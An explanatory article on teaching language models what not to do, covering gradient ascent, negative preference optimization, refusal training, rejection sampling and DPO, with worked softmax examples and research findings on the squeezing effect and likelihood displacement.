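# Teaching language models what not to do: how negative training examples work and why they can destabilize a model

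## Four ways to teach a language model what not to do

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and software draws the output from those probabilities. Models learn these probabilities from large amounts of human writing, which includes instructions for hurting people, private data, copyrighted books and mistakes. Developers therefore spend part of the later training on outputs they don't want a model to produce. A *negative example* is an output that training tries to make less likely, or that a trainer shows the model as something to avoid.

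Negative examples are cheap to collect because users report bad outputs and red teams (people who probe a model for failures) find more, whereas good answers often need a paid writer. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) give this as a reason for training on bad examples alone. They add that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers before trying to produce helpful ones, because one terrible reply can destroy the trust built by hundreds of decent ones.

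A bad example carries less information than a good one because it identifies an answer whose probability should fall without identifying one whose probability should rise. Probabilities sum to one, so other outputs gain whatever the bad answer loses, but the example does not determine which ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Because their method has no good answers to learn from, they aim only for output that is not harmful, and they count nonsense strings as a success.

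Negative examples show a model what not to say, but not what to say instead. Developers have four ways of dealing with this. *Gradient ascent* trains the model to make the bad text less likely. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) does the same, but its effect weakens as the text becomes less likely. *Refusal training* gives the model a substitute answer to imitate, and *rejection sampling* discards bad answers and trains the model on the rest.

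### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

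Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\pi(v)$ its probability.

Yao and colleagues use the example request "How can I hurt people most efficiently?" They note that in a model without safety training, the next token is likely to be something like "Gun", "Poison" or "Fire". Suppose the only possible tokens are those three and "I", which could begin the sentence "I can't help with that". If their logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0 (invented numbers), softmax gives about 64% for "Gun", 24% for "Poison", 9% for "Fire" and 3% for "I".

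Now cut the logit of "Gun" from 3 to 0 and leave the others alone. "Gun" drops to 8%. "Poison" climbs to 61%, "Fire" to 22% and "I" to 8%. The push did exactly what the trainer asked of it, and the model's favourite answer is now a different weapon. (In a real network one update shifts many logits at once, so the outcome is harder to predict than this.)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the request and the preceding tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An answer's *log-probability* is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It is zero when the answer is certain and falls without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero.

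### How training moves probability

The standard training loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the next token in the training text, so the loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. *Gradient descent* reduces this loss. The gradient is the direction in which changing the network's weights raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies this procedure to requests paired with chosen answers, so the model learns to imitate those answers.

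Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, with weights $\theta$, step size $\lambda$ and a loss $\ell$ on request $x$ and unwanted answer $y$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y)$$

The loss on the unwanted text goes up, which is the same as saying that its log-probability goes down.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, contains a formula that makes many methods easy to line up. Leaving out its averaging over tokens, the update is

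$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the training text, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over it, and the coefficient $c$ sets the direction and strength of the push. Supervised fine-tuning has $c = 1$ throughout. Rejection sampling has $c = 1$ for accepted answers and zero for discarded ones. Gradient ascent fits the same mould with $c = -1$.

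The source $\mathcal{D}$ matters as much as the sign. Training is *on-policy* when the current model produced the outputs, and *off-policy* when they came from another source or an older version of the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people who train on preference data also apply "on-policy" to outputs from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The strict sense is more useful for negative examples, because an off-policy bad answer may be text that the model had almost no chance of writing.

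### Measuring how far a model has moved

Most of these methods keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The usual measure of distance from it is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ match and grows as they become more different. In the four-token example, with the new distribution as $P$ and the old one as $Q$, it is about 0.70.

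The two directions give different values, and trainers choose between them deliberately. Reinforcement learning usually puts the trained model in the place of $P$ and subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, from the reward. Yao and colleagues put the original model in the place of $P$ and measure the divergence on ordinary questions. They chose this direction because it forces the trained model to keep giving probability to everything the original could produce.

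*Entropy*, $-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$, measures how widely a single distribution spreads its probability. The starting distribution in the example has an entropy of about 0.95, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. A model with very low entropy nearly always gives the same output. Entropy and KL divergence measure different kinds of damage, since a model can drift far from its reference without losing variety, or lose much of its variety after a fairly small drift.

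### Learning from a good and a bad answer together

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss that uses both kinds of example at once. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a request $x$ with two answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimizes the average over such pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

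The ratio $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For the preferred answer, the logarithm of this ratio starts at zero and becomes positive once training has made that answer more likely. The second term is the same logarithm for the rejected answer. It is subtracted, so the loss falls when that answer becomes less likely. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps the difference to a number between zero and one, and the negative logarithm of that number is the loss. At the start both logarithms are zero, so $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is 0.69.

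The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its reference. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the two ratios need to shift to make the loss small, so the model stays closer to the reference.

This form follows from two assumptions. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden quality score $r$ and a person prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The second is that the ideal model maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues show that the score then equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this term and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$. DPO therefore needs no separate network to score answers.

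One part of the DPO gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$, another lowers that of $y_l$, and a shared weight multiplies both. That weight is close to one when the model, measured against its reference, ranks the pair in the wrong order. It shrinks towards zero as the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin, which weakens the downward push on $y_l$. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further.

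### Rewards for right and wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has the model attempt a problem, gives the attempt a reward of +1 or −1, and updates the weights in proportion to

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the earlier scheme with the reward as the coefficient, so training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. It uses the logarithm of the probability because the model samples its own attempts, and the reward times the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over those samples, equals the gradient of the expected reward.

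*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits this objective into its positive and negative halves and trains on each separately. Training on the negative half alone is *negative-only training*, in which every update lowers the probability of bad outputs without directly raising that of a chosen good one. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the combined objective as fine-tuning on the correct attempts and unlearning on the wrong ones. "Unlearning" is apt because a reward of −1 produces the gradient-ascent step, applied to text that the model has just written.

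*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the coefficient for every token in that answer. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets a coefficient of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight rewards are identical, every coefficient is zero, so the rewards don't push the model.

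Strictly on-policy training would need fresh answers after every update, which is slow. As Xiong and colleagues explain, trainers usually take several steps on one batch instead. They multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they clip that ratio to a narrow band around one. In a wrong answer, once a token's ratio falls below the band, Lambert notes, its gradient is zero until the next batch. Plain gradient ascent on a fixed collection of bad text has no such limit.

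Researchers often score these models by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual remedy, which is to draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ among them includes a success:

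$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of 50 correct answers in 200. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and pass@10 is already above 0.94. The estimate is sound only if the samples are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

How the score changes with $k$ is of particular interest for negative training. A model scores well on pass@1 if it puts most of its probability on one correct answer. At large $k$, it scores well if any of its varied attempts is correct, so a method that raises pass@1 by destroying variety can lower the score at large $k$.

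### One harmful request under four methods

Return to the model that answers "How can I hurt people most efficiently?" with a weapon.

In gradient ascent, the trainer puts the request and a harmful answer into a *forget set*, the data whose influence the trainer wants to remove. Every step lowers the log-probability of that answer given that request. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the rationale in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The model learned such text by gradient descent, so gradient ascent on the same loss should roughly undo that learning. The loss includes no other answer. Because a log-probability has no lower bound, the loss also has no natural stopping point, and the trainer has to decide when to stop.

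Few people use gradient ascent alone. They often add a second loss that keeps the model's behaviour steady on a *retain set*, data where it should not change. Yao and colleagues do this with a KL term on ordinary questions. They also train the model to respond to harmful requests with unrelated answers drawn at random from ordinary data. This gives the model a target, though an arbitrary one, so their full recipe is no longer negative-only training.

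NPO starts from the same harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues removed the preferred answer from the DPO loss, so training only lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and does so less strongly as that answer becomes unlikely relative to the reference model. The loss doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

Refusal training applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to harmful requests paired with replies such as "I can't help with that." The harmful answer need not appear in the data. It becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely, which also lowers the probability of every other reply to that request, including a thoughtful one that asks whether the user is all right. Although the purpose is to prevent a behavior, the model learns by imitating a target reply, so the coefficient in the common formula is +1, as it would be for teaching a model to write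 sonnets.

The target can be an uninformed reply such as "I don't know" instead of a refusal, as in an unlearning loss that Zhang and colleagues describe. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) includes a looser variant among its baselines, which fine-tunes the model on answers labelled safe in the hope that it forgets the harmful ones. On the training requests, all of these methods determine which replies gain the probability that the unwanted answers lose. It is uncertain which other requests will now get the same reply.

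In rejection sampling, the trainer samples a batch of the model's own answers to the request (Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more per prompt as typical), has a checker or a scoring model judge them, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. If 17 of 20 answers name a weapon and three decline, the model trains on the three. The other 17 have a coefficient of zero, so they affect training only by being left out, and training never pushes the model away from them.

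This works only if the model already produces some acceptable answers. If all 20 answers to a request are harmful, a trainer who keeps only answers above some standard will have no examples to train on for that request. A trainer who instead keeps the highest-scoring answer to each request, a rule that Lambert also describes, will fine-tune the model on the least bad of the 20 harmful answers.

Each method amounts to a bet on where the probability taken from the harmful answer will go.

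| Method | What it pushes down | What it pushes up | What it assumes about the freed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The harmful answer, for as long as training runs | Nothing in particular | It will land on harmless text, and the rest of the model will survive the push |
| NPO | The harmful answer, until it is unlikely relative to the reference model | Nothing in particular | It will land on harmless text if the push fades early enough |
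| Refusal training | Nothing directly; all other replies to the request lose share | A written refusal | It will go to the refusal on harmful requests and stay where it was on harmless ones |
| Rejection sampling | Nothing directly; answers outside the accepted set lose share | The model's own accepted answers | The accepted answers are good enough, and varied enough, to receive it |

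## What lowering one answer's probability does to all the others

In the weapon example, the trainer lowered only the logit of "Gun", so the probability of every other answer rose by the same factor. But a gradient ascent step against one answer changes every logit, and it raises the logit of a likely answer much more than that of an unlikely one.

### The softmax gradient

Take a single position in the text and treat the logits as numbers that the trainer can adjust directly. The log-probability of answer $y$ is

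$$\log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising $z_y$ increases the first term at a rate of 1. It also enlarges the sum, whose logarithm grows at a rate of $p(y)$, so the net slope is $1 - p(y)$. Any other logit $z_j$ appears only inside the sum, and its slope is $-p(j)$. To lower $\log p(y)$ by a gradient step of size $\eta$, move every logit against its slope:

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p(y)), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p(j) \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

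Softmax computes an answer's probability as a fraction, with the exponential of that answer's logit on top and the sum of the exponentials of all the answers' logits on the bottom. A gradient step that lowers the probability makes the top smaller and the bottom larger. The largest term in the sum grows fastest when its logit rises, so raising the logit of the most probable other answer is the most efficient way to enlarge the bottom. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses this to explain why penalizing one answer reinforces whichever other answer is already most probable.

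### Four answers and three updates

Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. The table shows the result of one step with $\eta = 1$, which is large enough to make the effects easy to see.

| Update | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Penalize D | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| Penalize A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
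| Raise C | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 1.12 |

Penalizing D lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises those of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.14. B and C still lose probability because A's logit rises by more. D started with a probability of only 0.01 and loses less than 0.008 of it, while A gains 0.092. More than nine tenths of A's gain therefore comes from B and C, even though the penalty applies only to D.

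Penalizing A has a milder effect. Its logit falls by only 0.40, since $1 - p(A)$ is 0.40, and the logits of the other three rise by 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. A loses a lot of probability and none of the others is dominant, so all three gain, B the most, and the distribution becomes flatter.

Raising C reverses the signs. C's logit rises by 0.86, while A's falls by 0.60, B's by 0.25 and D's by 0.01. The answer with the most probability takes the largest cut, so C draws level with A, and D ends up very slightly ahead of where it began. (Raising A would have sharpened the distribution instead. Positive training flattens only when its target is not already the favourite.)

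A short formula tells the bystanders that gain from the ones that lose. For a small step against $y$, the log-probability of any other answer $j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(j) \approx \eta\,\Big[\,p(j) + p(y) - \sum_k p(k)^2\,\Big]$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same answer, so it measures how concentrated the distribution is. Here it is 0.44. When D is the target, a bystander needs a probability above roughly 0.43 to gain, and only A has that. When A is the target, every bystander gains because $p(y)$ is 0.60, which is already above 0.44. Bystanders therefore tend to lose probability when the target is unlikely and the distribution is concentrated, and a language model's next-token distribution is often very concentrated.

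Repeating the step makes the problem worse. After five steps lowering D's probability, A has risen to 0.98, while B has fallen from 0.25 to 0.017 and C from 0.14 to 0.007. D is at about two in a million. The model started with three reasonable answers and now almost always answers A, even though the trainer gave no feedback on A, B or C.

### A loss with no floor

A log-probability has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling no matter how many steps training runs. D's log-probability falls from −4.6 to −13.0 over the five steps, at which point D would appear about once in 450,000 sampled answers. Even then, each further unit of decrease in D's log-probability lowers the loss by as much as it did at the beginning.

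*RIFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) states the problem as a theorem about the loss $-r \log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $r$ is a reward that is negative for a bad answer. As a bad answer's probability approaches zero, the loss goes to minus infinity and its derivative with respect to that probability, $-r/\pi(y \mid x)$, grows without limit. The paper concludes that a model becomes more unstable the better it suppresses a bad answer. It attributes numerical overflow, and the model's forgetting of what it had learned from good data, to this singularity.

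The formula above seems to contradict this, because it gives a push on the logit of $1 - p(y)$, which never exceeds 1. Both statements are correct. They are derivatives with respect to different things, linked by the chain rule. With $r = -1$,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{p}}_{\text{slope in } p} \times \underbrace{p\,(1-p)}_{\text{how } p \text{ responds to } z_y} = 1 - p$$

At a probability of one in a million, the slope in $p$ is a million, but moving the logit by one unit changes $p$ by only about a millionth. The two cancel almost exactly. Since an optimizer adjusts weights, which act on the probability through the logits, the bounded figure is the relevant one. (Overflow is still possible in careless code that computes the tiny probability first and takes its logarithm afterwards.)

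So the softmax gradient does not explode, but under a penalty the push never stops. Ordinary supervised training has the same factor, $1 - p(y)$, which shrinks as the model learns because $p(y)$ approaches 1. A penalty drives $p(y)$ toward 0 instead, so the factor approaches 1 and the push settles at full strength.

Answers other than A and D keep losing probability even after D has almost none. When A holds nearly all the probability, the sum of the squared probabilities is close to 1. Each further small step then lowers the log-probability of D by about $2\eta$ and that of every other answer except A by about $\eta$, or half as much, for as long as training continues.

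### Penalties that fade

One remedy is to make the penalty weaken as the bad answer becomes less likely. NPO does this by weighting the gradient of the logarithm. Liu and colleagues instead drop the logarithm for negative examples and penalize the probability itself, which keeps each example's loss between 0 and $-r$ (a positive number, because $r$ is negative). They justify this with the approximation $\log u \approx u - 1$, which holds near $u = 1$. They acknowledge that it is inaccurate near zero, where a suppressed answer ends up, but use it there because its slope stays constant. The push on the logit is this constant slope multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so it shrinks to zero as $p$ does.

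GRPO already has a version of this, because it uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one instead of the log-probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that when a token has a negative coefficient, every alternative's logit still rises in proportion to that alternative's current probability, but each rise is also multiplied by the penalized token's current probability. On the first step after sampling, the old probability in the denominator cancels this factor. On later steps with the same batch, the rises shrink as the penalized token's probability falls. Because the factor is the same for every alternative, the logits of the likelier ones still rise the most.

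*Unlikelihood training*, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the loss $-\log(1 - p(y))$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the bad output $y$ has no probability left. Its derivative with respect to the logit of $y$ is $p(y)$. In the four-answer example, one unlikelihood step against D barely changes the probabilities, which still round to 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. A step against A lowers A's probability from 0.60 to 0.38, a larger drop than with the log loss.

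That second result is a weakness of the method because the tokens a model is nearly certain of are mostly not what makes an answer bad. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negative Self-Distillation* that tokens with a probability above 0.9 tend to be prepositions, punctuation and the fixed endings of phrases. Commas, for example, are as common in sound reasoning as in flawed reasoning, but unlikelihood training applied to every token penalizes them most strongly.

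Their fix is to pass the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which turns it into $1/(2-p)$. The downward push on the target's logit becomes $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1 and is largest at $p = 2/3$. The following table compares this push under the four losses, for $\eta = 1$.

| Penalty on the bad output | Push at $p = 0.01$ | Push at $p = 0.50$ | Push at $p = 0.99$ |
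|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ (gradient ascent) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| $p$ (linear) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| $-\log(1-p)$ (unlikelihood) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| $1/(2-p)$ (sigmoid of unlikelihood) | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Pei and colleagues also choose which tokens to penalize. They run a frozen copy of the model twice on each text, once with the plain problem and once with an added instruction, such as to reason like a careless student. A token is penalized only if the added instruction made it more likely, and the penalty grows with the difference. On Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, the full method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7.5 percentage points. The full method also includes a KL term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Without that term, training on the same model collapsed at around the 120th step,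 despite the bounded penalty and the selection of tokens. Even when the penalty on each token fades, many small updates can evidently still add up to a large change in the model.

### How an update reaches other prompts

So far the damage has stayed at one position of one text. In a real network every prompt shares the same weights, so a penalty in one place changes predictions elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the standard way to track this. They write $x_u$ for the input in the update and $x_o$ for an input that the researcher merely observes. After one small step, the log-probabilities at $x_o$ change by

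$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the push at the training input. For supervised fine-tuning it is the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the target answer and zeros elsewhere, which is the softmax gradient derived above. Gradient ascent flips the sign.
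- $\mathcal{K}$ is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. It multiplies the gradients of the logits at the two inputs, and so measures how far a change in weights that moves a logit at $x_u$ also moves the logits at $x_o$. If the two inputs depend on the weights in unrelated ways, it is close to zero and the update stays local.
- $\mathcal{A}$ converts the changes in logits at $x_o$ into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, so that the total remains one.

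The simplest case is a network in which only the last layer is trained. The earlier layers turn each prompt into a fixed list of numbers, its *feature vector*. The kernel for two prompts is then a single number, the dot product of their feature vectors, and an update on one prompt changes the other's logits in the same pattern but by smaller amounts.

The penalty on D can also lower D's probability at a second prompt, where D is the right answer. Suppose the model's probabilities there are 0.25 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.60 for D, and the kernel passes on half of each logit change. One step against D at the first prompt then lowers D at the second from 0.60 to 0.42 and raises A from 0.25 to 0.39. D loses eighteen percentage points at the second prompt, compared with less than one at the first, where it was wrong. A needs only a little probability at the second prompt to benefit,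 because the update carries over half of the increase in A's logit from the first.

It is hard to guess from the meaning of two texts how much training on one will affect the other. In a small image classifier that Ren and Sutherland trained on handwritten digits, learning a 4 also raised the probability of "4" on pictures of a 9, as expected from their similar shapes. But in language models, answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another even when their subjects were different, apparently because they share a house style. Supervised training on many question-and-answer pairs also made the models more likely to answer the question from one pair with the answer from another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations.

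For full answers, the formula sums over token positions, and the "input" at each position is the prompt plus the answer tokens before it. Two different answers to the same prompt therefore count as different inputs, with their own kernel between them. Through that kernel, raising or lowering one answer's probability can also change the probability of a paraphrase that never appeared in the training data. According to Ren, the effect on any other text depends on how strong the disturbance is at the training example, how similar the two texts are, and how confident the model currently is in the other text.

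### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland use the term *squeezing effect* for the shift of probability to a model's most likely output when training lowers the probability of an unlikely one. They make a stronger and a weaker claim about this effect, and later writers tend not to distinguish the two.

Two claims are guarantees. They proved both for a single gradient-ascent step on a softmax classifier with fixed features:

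- The penalized output always becomes less likely.
- The most likely of the other outputs always becomes more likely.

The other three are trends, which their analysis and simulations support but which can fail in particular cases:

- Among the remaining outputs, likely ones tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- The more concentrated the distribution, the more of the outputs lose, until only the favourite gains.
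- The less likely the penalized output was to begin with, the worse the loss for the others.

The formula for bystanders shows which of them gain probability. The favourite always does, because its probability always exceeds the threshold set by the sum of squares. Whether any other bystander exceeds it depends on the numbers, and the threshold is higher when the distribution is more concentrated or the target is less likely. If all outputs start out equally likely, every bystander exceeds the threshold and they all gain equally. The favourite is only the output the model already preferred, so its gain doesn't mean it is a good answer.

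Ren and Sutherland simulated a model with 50 possible outputs. When the probabilities were nearly equal, penalising one output spread its lost probability evenly over the other 49. They then made outputs 5 to 11 the most likely, with 11 the highest. Penalising output 11 moved most of its probability to 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalising output 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of output 11 and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 outputs, and language models choose among tens of thousands. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, later reproduced the same kind of redistribution in a similar classifier.

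A larger step size amplifies all of these trends. The effective step size in this setting is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. Trainers usually run DPO at a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, and Ren and Sutherland think this has been hiding the problem.

Because of the third trend, it matters where bad examples come from. Penalizing an off-policy answer that the model would almost never have written is like penalizing D. Penalizing an answer the model has just sampled is closer to penalizing A, because the model more often gave such an answer a high probability. The effect on the other answers can differ considerably between the two cases, even though the loss and its sign are the same.

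### Where the probability went in real models

Ren and Sutherland tested this on open models from two families, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion). They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They picked 500 of the 5,000 as probes and wrote or generated more responses to each prompt: paraphrases of both answers, answers to unrelated questions, a random English sentence and scrambled words. They tracked the log-probability of each type of response during training.

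During supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the probability of those answers rose steadily. Paraphrases and other fluent text also became slightly more likely at first, because the kernel links them to the preferred answers, but then became less likely as the preferred answers took up more of the total probability. Scrambled words became less likely from the start.

Under DPO, the probabilities of nearly all the answers fell, and much faster. The rejected answers fell fastest, followed by their paraphrases and then paraphrases of the preferred answers. The preferred answers fell most slowly, but after a while they fell too, even though half of the loss pushes them up. This is called *likelihood displacement*, and it puzzled the people who first reported it. The kernel would produce this ordering, because pushing an answer up or down also pushes its paraphrases in the same direction.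 The general decline needs another explanation, because probabilities sum to one and other outputs must have become more likely.

To find it, Ren and Sutherland fed the model the preferred answer token by token and added up the log-probability of the most likely next token at each step. The total for this "greedy" answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had moved the preferred answers from −130 to −90. So DPO raised the probability of the greedy answer, which no one had chosen as a target, faster than supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of its actual targets.

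This is good evidence that the distributions became sharper where the theory predicts they should. It is weaker evidence about the text users would see, because the greedy total follows the words of the preferred answer rather than a full reply written by the model. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharpening could plausibly help explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrase after long preference training, but they don't claim to have demonstrated this.

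The probability of all tracked responses fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning than after one. This fits the trends, since longer fine-tuning on preferred answers sharpens the distribution and leaves the rejected answers less likely when DPO starts penalizing them.

### Training on the rejected answers first

If penalizing unlikely outputs does the most harm, a trainer could make the bad answers more likely before penalizing them. Ren and Sutherland tried this with an "extended" recipe that runs supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then runs ordinary DPO. Training on rejected answers as if they were good is less perverse than it sounds, because many of them are decent replies that came second.

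In this version, the greedy total dropped when DPO began because the penalties now fell on answers near the top of the distribution. The probabilities of the other responses declined more slowly. To test whether users would benefit, Ren and Sutherland had Qwen1.5-1.8B answer 1,000 test questions after training with each recipe, then had GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judge which answer was better.

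| Epochs of DPO | Extended recipe preferred, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Extended recipe preferred, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extended model is slightly worse, as expected after imitating inferior answers. After DPO, it wins every comparison, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The judges differ by up to fourteen points, and with about 1,000 questions, a result of 51.5% is hard to distinguish from a tie. Ren and Sutherland also excluded degenerate replies, such as endless repetition, so the figures omit the failure that squeezing seems most likely to cause. Both models produced such replies, but the extended model produced fewer.

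DPO can improve a model's answers despite squeezing, even when every response that researchers track becomes less probable. After four epochs of the ordinary DPO recipe, the model beat the version it started from in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 64% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

Mouiche and Bahi got a less encouraging result from the same remedy. They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs and measured changes in log-probability from the start of DPO. With plain DPO, preferred answers fell by 11.9, rejected answers by 26.4, and unrelated responses, which do not appear in the DPO loss, by 27.6. When the rejected answers were made more probable before DPO, preferred answers fell by 12.2, slightly more than with plain DPO, though the drop for unrelated responses shrank to 20.3. The two results can both be right, because the models differ in size and family and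 Mouiche and Bahi did not compare written answers for this purpose. Still, the remedy does not reliably keep preferred answers from losing probability.

Their own method, applied during DPO, gives the rejected half of the loss a weight between zero and one, based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected answer. With their settings, the weight is near one when that mean is well above 0.10 and falls below 0.01 as the mean approaches zero. The penalty therefore nearly disappears where the theory predicts the worst squeezing. With this weighting, preferred answers gained 1.2 and unrelated ones lost only 1.4. However, the method separated preferred from rejected answers less, widening the gap by 8.5, compared with 14.5 under plain DPO.

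The weight also makes the upward push on the preferred answer last longer. DPO pushes less on a pair as its measured gap grows, and Mouiche and Bahi note that shrinking the rejected term keeps this gap small. Some of the improvement in preferred answers may come from this longer push, so the result doesn't prove that penalties on unlikely answers cause the damage.

### Limits of the theory

The proofs cover one training step on a classifier with fixed features and a trainable last layer. Language models train for thousands of steps, and every layer changes. To extend the analysis over a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the kernel stays fairly stable, meaning that the inputs a training example affects most at the start remain the ones it affects most later. They checked this directly for the digit classifier. Calculating the full kernel for language models requires too much compute,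 so they tracked a lower bound on its size, which stayed steady in their runs.

Their framework also assumes that during training the model scores a fixed text, predicting each token from the words that precede it in that text. This assumption holds for supervised fine-tuning and off-policy DPO. They say the framework does not directly cover reinforcement learning methods that give each token its own signal, and they did not test on-policy variants of DPO because the responses change as the model does.

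The most awkward gap concerns preference pairs, the very case the theory set out to explain. The squeezing proof treats the penalty alone, whereas DPO pairs it with a push towards a preferred answer. Suppose that both answers are single tokens following the same prompt and that the two pushes are equally strong. Adding the softmax gradients gives

$$\Delta z_{\text{preferred}} = +\eta, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_j = 0 \text{ for all others}$$

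The terms that favoured the most likely answer cancel. With C preferred and D rejected in the four-answer example, C rises from 0.14 to 0.31 and A falls from 0.60 to 0.49. The one-step theory therefore predicts no squeezing here, and Ren acknowledges that this contradicts what happens in DPO.

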